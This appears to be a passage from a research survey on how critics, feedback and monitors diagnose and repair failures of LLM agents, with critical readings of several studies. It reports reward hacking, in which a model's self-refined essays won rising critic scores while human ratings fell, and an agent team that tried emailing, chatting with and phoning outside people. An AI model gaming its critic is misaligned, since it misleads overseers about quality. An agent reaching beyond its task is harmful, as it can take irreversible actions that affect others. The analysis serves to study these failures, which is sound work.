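| Tests of the result | Whether the work meets the tested requirements | Untested requirements, and which step caused a failure |
| Execution results | Crashes, actual output and changes to files or records | Whether the agent ran the right program or took the right action |
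| Retrieved documents | Facts that the agent lacked or got wrong | Faulty reasoning, and errors in the documents |
| Cited lines of the trajectory | Conflicts between steps, or with the task | False information that nothing in the record contradicts |
| Another model | Mistakes typical of the agent's model | Mistakes that both models make |
| The same model | Random slips, and errors that are easy to check | Its own misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge |

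The ranking of evidence can change with the quality of the source. A good document is better evidence than bad tests, like those GPT-4 wrote for itself when using Reflexion on MBPP. Evidence must also be specific enough to act on, as the DecompGym results showed.

A critic can also make a bad diagnosis from good evidence. Requiring quotations, as TrajDebug does, limits what a critic can invent, but the critic may still quote accurately and blame a harmless error. Even a correct account of what failed does not guarantee that the agent will succeed, as MiniMax's results with test feedback showed.

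A second critic adds the most evidence when its mistakes are independent of the first critic's. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and each of two critics approves 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. An answer that one critic approves is right 75 percent of the time. If the critics err independently, an answer that both approve is right 90 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the second approval leaves that figure at 75 percent.

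Huang and colleagues found that debate between copies of one model was less useful than a majority vote. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers per problem, solved 83.0 percent of problems. A majority vote over nine separate answers solved 88.2 percent. Tayal and colleagues likewise conclude that debate helps only when the models are genuinely diverse.

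### Optimising against a flawed critic

A critic's errors do more harm when an agent repeatedly revises its work to satisfy the critic. Suppose an agent writes four equally good drafts, and the critic's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will overstate its draft's quality by about one point on average. If the critic's errors are systematic, such as a preference for ornate language, each round of revision can also move the work further in that direction. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to measure.

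*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Human readers with a background in the humanities then scored the essays by the same criteria, without knowing which round each came from.

With GPT-3.5, the critic's scores rose well above the human scores, which had fallen by the last round. The critic and the human readers agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, human readers saw no further improvement after the first rewrite, and in some cases saw a decline. The scores diverged less with GPT-4, whose later essays human readers also found improved.

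For these essays, the gap between the critic's scores and the human ones seems to have come more from the critic and writer sharing the same context than from their being the same model. Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was large when the critic and writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when they shared three rounds instead of one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a critic should judge each attempt without the history of the discussion.

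A critic with a fresh context still has its standing biases, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge to compare revisions it had not helped to write. When Gemini 3 Flash had fixed a planted error only with user feedback, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6 percent of the time. On real conversations, the figure was 34 percent. The researchers found that the judge favoured changes in style over changes in substance. An agent that kept whichever version this judge chose would often discard the one that fixed the problem.

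## When and in what form should a diagnosis reach the agent?

A correct diagnosis can still fail to help if the agent ignores it, can't act on it or receives it at the wrong moment. Models often repeat a wrong answer even after feedback from a critic that has the correct one. The best evidence on timing comes from a 2026 system that shows an agent lessons from past failures only when the agent seems to be failing in a similar way. This worked better than always keeping the lessons in the prompt. Some failed runs also succeed when they are restarted from a suspected mistake with changed instructions, but the main test of that method didn't include unguided reruns for comparison.

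### Models can ignore good feedback

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well models use feedback when the critic has almost everything it needs. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote feedback and the solver tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt. This continued for up to ten rounds. The critic knew the correct answer and, for some tasks, had a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback so that the solver couldn't copy it.

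The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine sets of questions, including AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). They retried only the questions they got wrong, so scores could not fall.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Scores then levelled off below the researchers' estimate of what a model would score if it used all the feedback, allowing for some of that feedback being faulty. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25 percent short of that estimate on AIME and 3 to 8 percent short on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is roughly five to seven problems.

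Llama 4 Maverick did better when it received the critic's detailed comments than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. With the comments, it solved 73.3 percent of the AIME problems, eight more problems than without them. On GPQA, it reached 96.5 percent with the comments and about 86 percent without them.

That 86 percent is surprisingly low. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its third retry. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options. In another test, they had two Llama models generate 25 answers at a time and used a program to discard any that had already failed. Scores rose but fell short of the estimate, presumably because all 25 answers were sometimes repeats.

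Some of the feedback was less helpful than the design suggests. One question asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, with wheat, barley and millet among the options. The solver, Llama 4 Scout, chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. The critic was not allowed to name the right crop, so it advised the solver to review the history and find the cereal that first showed dramatic gains in yield. The solver chose wheat again. The researchers count this as resistance to feedback, but the critic never plainly said that wheat was wrong, and its hint fits wheat rather well.

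OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved by the reason for failure. Depending on the task, it attributed between 63 and 100 percent of these failures to resistance to the feedback. On MMLU Pro, it attributed almost a third to problems with the feedback itself.

### Why models resist

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why solvers resist feedback and found little support for them. Solvers did not resist feedback noticeably more on problems that needed more reasoning steps, or on questions about people and things with more Wikipedia page views. Different models resisted feedback on different questions, so a common set of especially hard questions was not the cause. Presenting the feedback as a conversation instead of a single prompt made little difference.

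Confidence was a better predictor. The researchers sampled 50 answers from the solver, grouped them by final answer and calculated the semantic entropy:

H = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the estimated probability that the solver gives an answer in group i. If all 50 answers agree, H is zero. As Jiang and colleagues report, high-confidence answers resisted correction. When H was near zero, the solvers corrected almost none of their errors, whereas at higher values they corrected about 40 to 80 percent.

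This result follows partly from how entropy was measured, because the solver had already read the feedback when it gave the 50 answers. A model that still gives the same wrong answer 50 times will almost certainly give it again next time. Low entropy is therefore a useful sign that a critique hasn't worked, but it doesn't explain why.

Waiting for an agent to acknowledge a critique reveals very little about what it will do next. When the researchers asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback, the answer was yes more than 95 percent of the time. The solvers also nearly always agreed to update their beliefs, but then often repeated the mistake.

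### How often to reflect during a run

Feedback during a run can stop a mistake from spreading, but it can also interrupt work that is going well. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) looked for the right balance in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, testing a GPT-4.1 agent on GAIA's 165 validation questions.

In one version, a reflection model summarised the work so far at every step, and the agent read the summary before continuing. In three others, a judge scored each step, and the agent received the summary only if the score was below that version's threshold of 2, 5 or 8. The threshold of 2 therefore triggered reflection least often. The table gives the published scores and the corresponding number of questions, including the number at each of GAIA's three difficulty levels.

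| When the agent reflected | Score (percent) | Solved, of 165 | Level 1, of 53 | Level 2, of 86 | Level 3, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.76 | 92 | 35 | 50 | 7 |
| Step scored below 2 | 56.36 | 93 | 38 | 48 | 7 |
| Step scored below 5 | 52.12 | 86 | 37 | 43 | 6 |
| Step scored below 8 | 53.33 | 88 | 35 | 46 | 7 |
| Every step | 55.15 | 91 | 38 | 44 | 9 |

(The paper's text gives 53.66 percent for the threshold of 8, but no whole number of questions out of 165 produces that score.)

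The OPPO team conclude that agents should reflect only at critical moments, because the threshold of 2 gave the best result. But that threshold beat no reflection by only one question and the worst setting by seven, or 4.2 points. Even the larger gap could easily be chance, given how much GAIA scores varied between identical runs in *Don't Lose the Thread*.

The scores also don't fall steadily as reflection becomes more frequent, since the agent did better when it reflected at every step than with a threshold of 5 or 8. Compared with no reflection, the agent that reflected at every step solved three more of the easiest questions, six fewer of the middle ones and two more of the hardest. These differences are too small to show whether the effect of reflection depends on difficulty. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely for this agent, but it can't identify the best schedule.

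Additional attempts produced a larger gain. When the agent answered each question four times and a model compared the answers and picked one, it got 104 questions right, 12 more than with a single attempt. Most of that gain depended on how the system chose the answer, since a majority vote scored only 56.8 percent. Four attempts also used far more computation than one, and the researchers did not give the reflection methods an equal amount.

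### When old lessons get in the way

Some systems turn diagnoses into general lessons and keep them in the prompt for later tasks. But a lesson from one failure may be bad advice when that failure isn't happening. For example, an agent whose searches keep returning nothing should broaden them, but one that has just found the right product should stop searching.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in WebShop, the simulated online shop, that had learned three recovery rules from an earlier task. On a new task it found a matching product, but with the rules still in its prompt it kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. The robot that failed to insert a nut after being given general advice on gripping had a similar problem.

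To measure the harm, Ji and colleagues started with ACE, an existing method that gives the agent a playbook of advice before each task. ACE built its playbook on 50 tasks, and the agent then attempted 50 others. Deleting the playbook's lessons about failures raised the average WebShop reward from 0.335 to 0.391 (out of 1). On Mind2Web Replay, where an agent follows recorded web tasks and can retry rejected actions, the share of steps completed rose from 0.562 to 0.643.

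The lessons themselves may have been bad. A second experiment therefore tested two versions of the agent with the same fixed playbook. Both saw matching lessons whenever the system detected a failure, but one also had the whole playbook in its prompt throughout. Keeping it there lowered the WebShop reward from 0.364 to 0.296 and Mind2Web completion from 0.651 to 0.599.

The scores are averages over five runs with standard deviations of about 0.02, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drops. But all the runs used the same 50 tasks, and the effect could be different on others. The extra length of the prompt may also have distracted the agents. A version with irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the loss came from agents applying lessons in the wrong situation.

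In another test, the system did even more damage by giving the agent guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not it had detected a problem. The agent's WebShop reward was 0.136, lower than the 0.170 it earned with no help. The agent bought something in 19 of 100 tasks, compared with 79 when the system first checked whether guidance was necessary.

Lessons that stay in the prompt are not always harmful overall. Even with its failure lessons, ACE did much better on WebShop than an agent without a playbook, which scored 0.186. TrajDebug's lessons also helped agents on new tasks, even though every lesson was available throughout. The Sentry results suggest the same material can help more if the agent sees it only when it applies.

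### How Sentry decides when to step in

Sentry is a monitoring system that runs alongside the agent and keeps its lessons outside the agent's prompt. It works as follows.

1. It checks whether the environment can execute the agent's next action. If not, it shows the agent the required format and asks for a corrected action.
2. If the action is valid, a model reads it together with the last five cycles of reasoning, action and observation. The model looks for signs that the agent is stuck, or that its reasoning doesn't fit its observations or actions.
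3. If it finds no problem, the agent continues without seeing any lessons. Otherwise, it labels the type of failure and gives the evidence.
4. The system retrieves at most five lessons for the same type of failure, preferably ones that share a more specific label, and uses them to guide the agent's next step.
5. After ten more cycles, a model judges whether the agent has recovered. Sentry stores a new lesson only if it has. The judge doesn't see the task's score.

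A fixed rule can monitor an agent with less computation, but it may raise false alarms. AgentGuard, an earlier system, warns an agent whose actions don't seem to change anything. On one WebShop task, the agent had correctly selected the product options, but the page looked the same afterward. After the warning, the agent left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

Ji and colleagues tested Sentry's guidance by copying runs at 200 points where Sentry was about to give it. One copy received the guidance and the other carried on without it, and neither received any later help. Within ten cycles, 121 of the guided copies had recovered, compared with 67 of the others. The guided copy's final score was higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and tied in 101.

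A third of the agents got back on track unaided, so counting every recovery would have overstated the benefit. Sentry's own model judged the recoveries, and human annotators agreed with 81.8 percent of the judgements in a sample. The final task scores don't depend on that model, and a split of 74 to 25 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Guidance also worked better when it matched the failure. Replacing the matching lessons with random ones from the playbook reduced performance by about 29 percent, averaged over two test suites. But matching made no difference in Aphale and Singh's much shorter robot tasks.

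On the full set of 100 WebShop tasks, Sentry raised the average reward from 0.170 to 0.468. Purchases rose from 23 to 79, but perfect purchases rose only from 6 to 14, so a large part of the gain came from getting the agent to complete purchases that were only partly correct. On 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the success rate rose from 20 to 30 percent, or five more tasks. Stuck agents were hardest to help on long software tasks, where Sentry classified only 34 percent of them as recovered.

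Across four test suites, the agent and Sentry together used 54 percent more tokens than the agent alone. The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that also did Sentry's monitoring. On two of the suites, Sentry produced similar gains with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Stronger agents may get stuck less often and so have less to gain.

### Going back to the suspected mistake

After a run fails, the agent can start again with advice, or the system can use selective replay to make a change at an earlier step. Advice is easy to provide and is enough when the same few instructions prevent most failures. Making a change at a suspicious step worked best in the web experiment by Luan and colleagues, but it depends much more on finding a useful place to intervene.

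Ma and colleagues designed DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", to test each diagnosis by acting on it. It has four stages.

1. A language model divides the failed run into trials. Each trial starts when the agents make or revise their plan and includes the steps they take to carry it out.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspected agent and step and explains what went wrong.
3. It writes a small change to address the problem. This can be a revised plan or a clearer instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent.
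4. The system restores the run to the suspected step, makes the change and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each change, because a single success could be luck.

Dividing the run gives the model a shorter record to read and lets the system test a separate explanation for each failed plan.

In one run, an agent team had to identify the architects of a Chicago landmark, starting from a NASA astronomy picture published in the first week of August 2015. The browsing agent scrolled through the archive and kept missing the right dates. DoVer changed the agent's instruction, telling it to search only that week, using words such as "horizon". The agent then found the picture, and the team worked out the answer.

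Another run shows how a test can expose a wrong diagnosis. The question was about the arrival time of a Florida train, and the model blamed the browsing agent for failing to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file. It followed the new instruction to open it, and the team failed again. The diagnosis might have seemed reasonable if it had only been written as a critique and never tested.

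The first two rows of the results table use tasks from the hand-crafted part of Who&When. The third adds easier GAIA questions, and the fourth uses GSMPlus, a set of maths problems. Ma and colleagues considered a diagnosis confirmed if at least two of the three new runs succeeded, and refuted if the agents followed the change in at least two runs but made little or no progress.

| Source of the failures | Changes tested | New runs that succeeded (percent) | Diagnoses confirmed (percent) | Diagnoses refuted (percent) |
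|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 21.2 |
| GAIA, level 1 | 63 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 23.8 |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0 | – | – |

DoVer therefore confirmed or refuted about 30 to 60 percent of the diagnoses on GAIA and AssistantBench. The success rates are shares of new runs, not of tasks. The GAIA failures in the second row averaged four trials each, so a typical task had about 12 new chances to succeed.

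Ma and colleagues do not report rerunning the agents from the same steps without guidance, so luck may account for some of the confirmed diagnoses. Luck is a particular concern with GSMPlus because the agents had solved about 91 percent of its 2,400 problems on the first attempt, and some of the remaining failures were probably slips that another attempt would fix. Luck probably explains less on hard web tasks, since changes at a random step rarely helped in the experiment by Luan and colleagues.

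The models that diagnosed the failure and wrote the change were also given the correct answer but instructed not to reveal it. The results therefore apply to developers studying failures on a test suite, not to users with new questions.

### When the agent can't follow the advice

DoVer's tests were inconclusive for 67 percent of the diagnoses on AssistantBench and 58 percent on the harder GAIA set, often because the agents did not carry out the changed instruction. Unlike the solvers that repeated rejected answers, some of these agents lacked the means to follow it.

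In one case, the browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. It had no tool for jumping to the bottom, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. The researchers then added one and improved the agent's handling of PDF files. With those repairs, DoVer could solve three GAIA tasks whose earlier tests had been inconclusive.

More feedback would not have solved the first problem, however well the critic described it, because the agent lacked a necessary tool. Such a diagnosis should go to the developer, who can add the tool. Sending it to the agent again uses up another attempt.

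### How Self-Refine and CRITIC compared

Ma and colleagues also tried adapted versions of Self-Refine and CRITIC on 26 failed GAIA runs. In the Self-Refine version, a model read the full record, criticised the final answer and wrote a new one. In the CRITIC version, the critique was added to the conversation as an extra message, and the agents had one more round to use their tools. Neither version repaired any of the 26 failures.

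The researchers' explanation is that the agents had strayed too far from the original mistake by the time the critique arrived. This is plausible, especially for the Self-Refine version, which could not look up missing information. But DoVer could intervene at several places and had three runs at each, so it had many more chances. A method that repairs 10 percent of failures would still repair none of 26 about 6 percent of the time. The result therefore makes a high repair rate unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

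Critiques of whole runs did better in the Terminal-Bench study by Liu and colleagues. Its agents restarted in a clean environment, whereas the CRITIC version here continued from the end of a failed run. They also used much newer models than the GAIA team's GPT-4o. Either difference could matter, so the failure of these two versions isn't good evidence against giving an agent a critique before a fresh start.

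AgentDebug, from *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also tests diagnoses by intervening in a run. According to Ji and colleagues, the work covers failures in memory, reasoning, planning and action, as well as in the system around the agent. Ma and colleagues consider its approach similar to DoVer's but less focused on teams of agents.

### The cost of going back

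Returning to an earlier step requires a record of everything the agents need to continue. For the team of agents that solved GSMPlus maths problems, the record contained the conversation, each agent's instructions and tools, and the language model's settings. Adding this feature to AG2, the software that ran the team, took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code. This team was a simple case because it had no lasting outside environment. A web agent's browsing history also has to be saved, and a coding agent would need its files restored.

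Ma and colleagues note that replay would take more work in systems whose agents run at the same time, or whose developers can't see or control the internal steps. They did not test it on long-running commercial systems or in settings where mistakes could be dangerous.

Some actions can't be reversed even with a perfect record. In the original Who&When run of the train question, the agents ran out of ideas and tried to email someone who might know the answer, then tried live chat and a phone call, all without success. If the email had gone out, restoring the run to an earlier step would have erased it from the agents' history but not from the recipient's inbox, and the agents might have sent it again.

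Replay is therefore best suited to test environments that developers can copy and reset. In live use, a warning is most valuable before an action that can't be undone.
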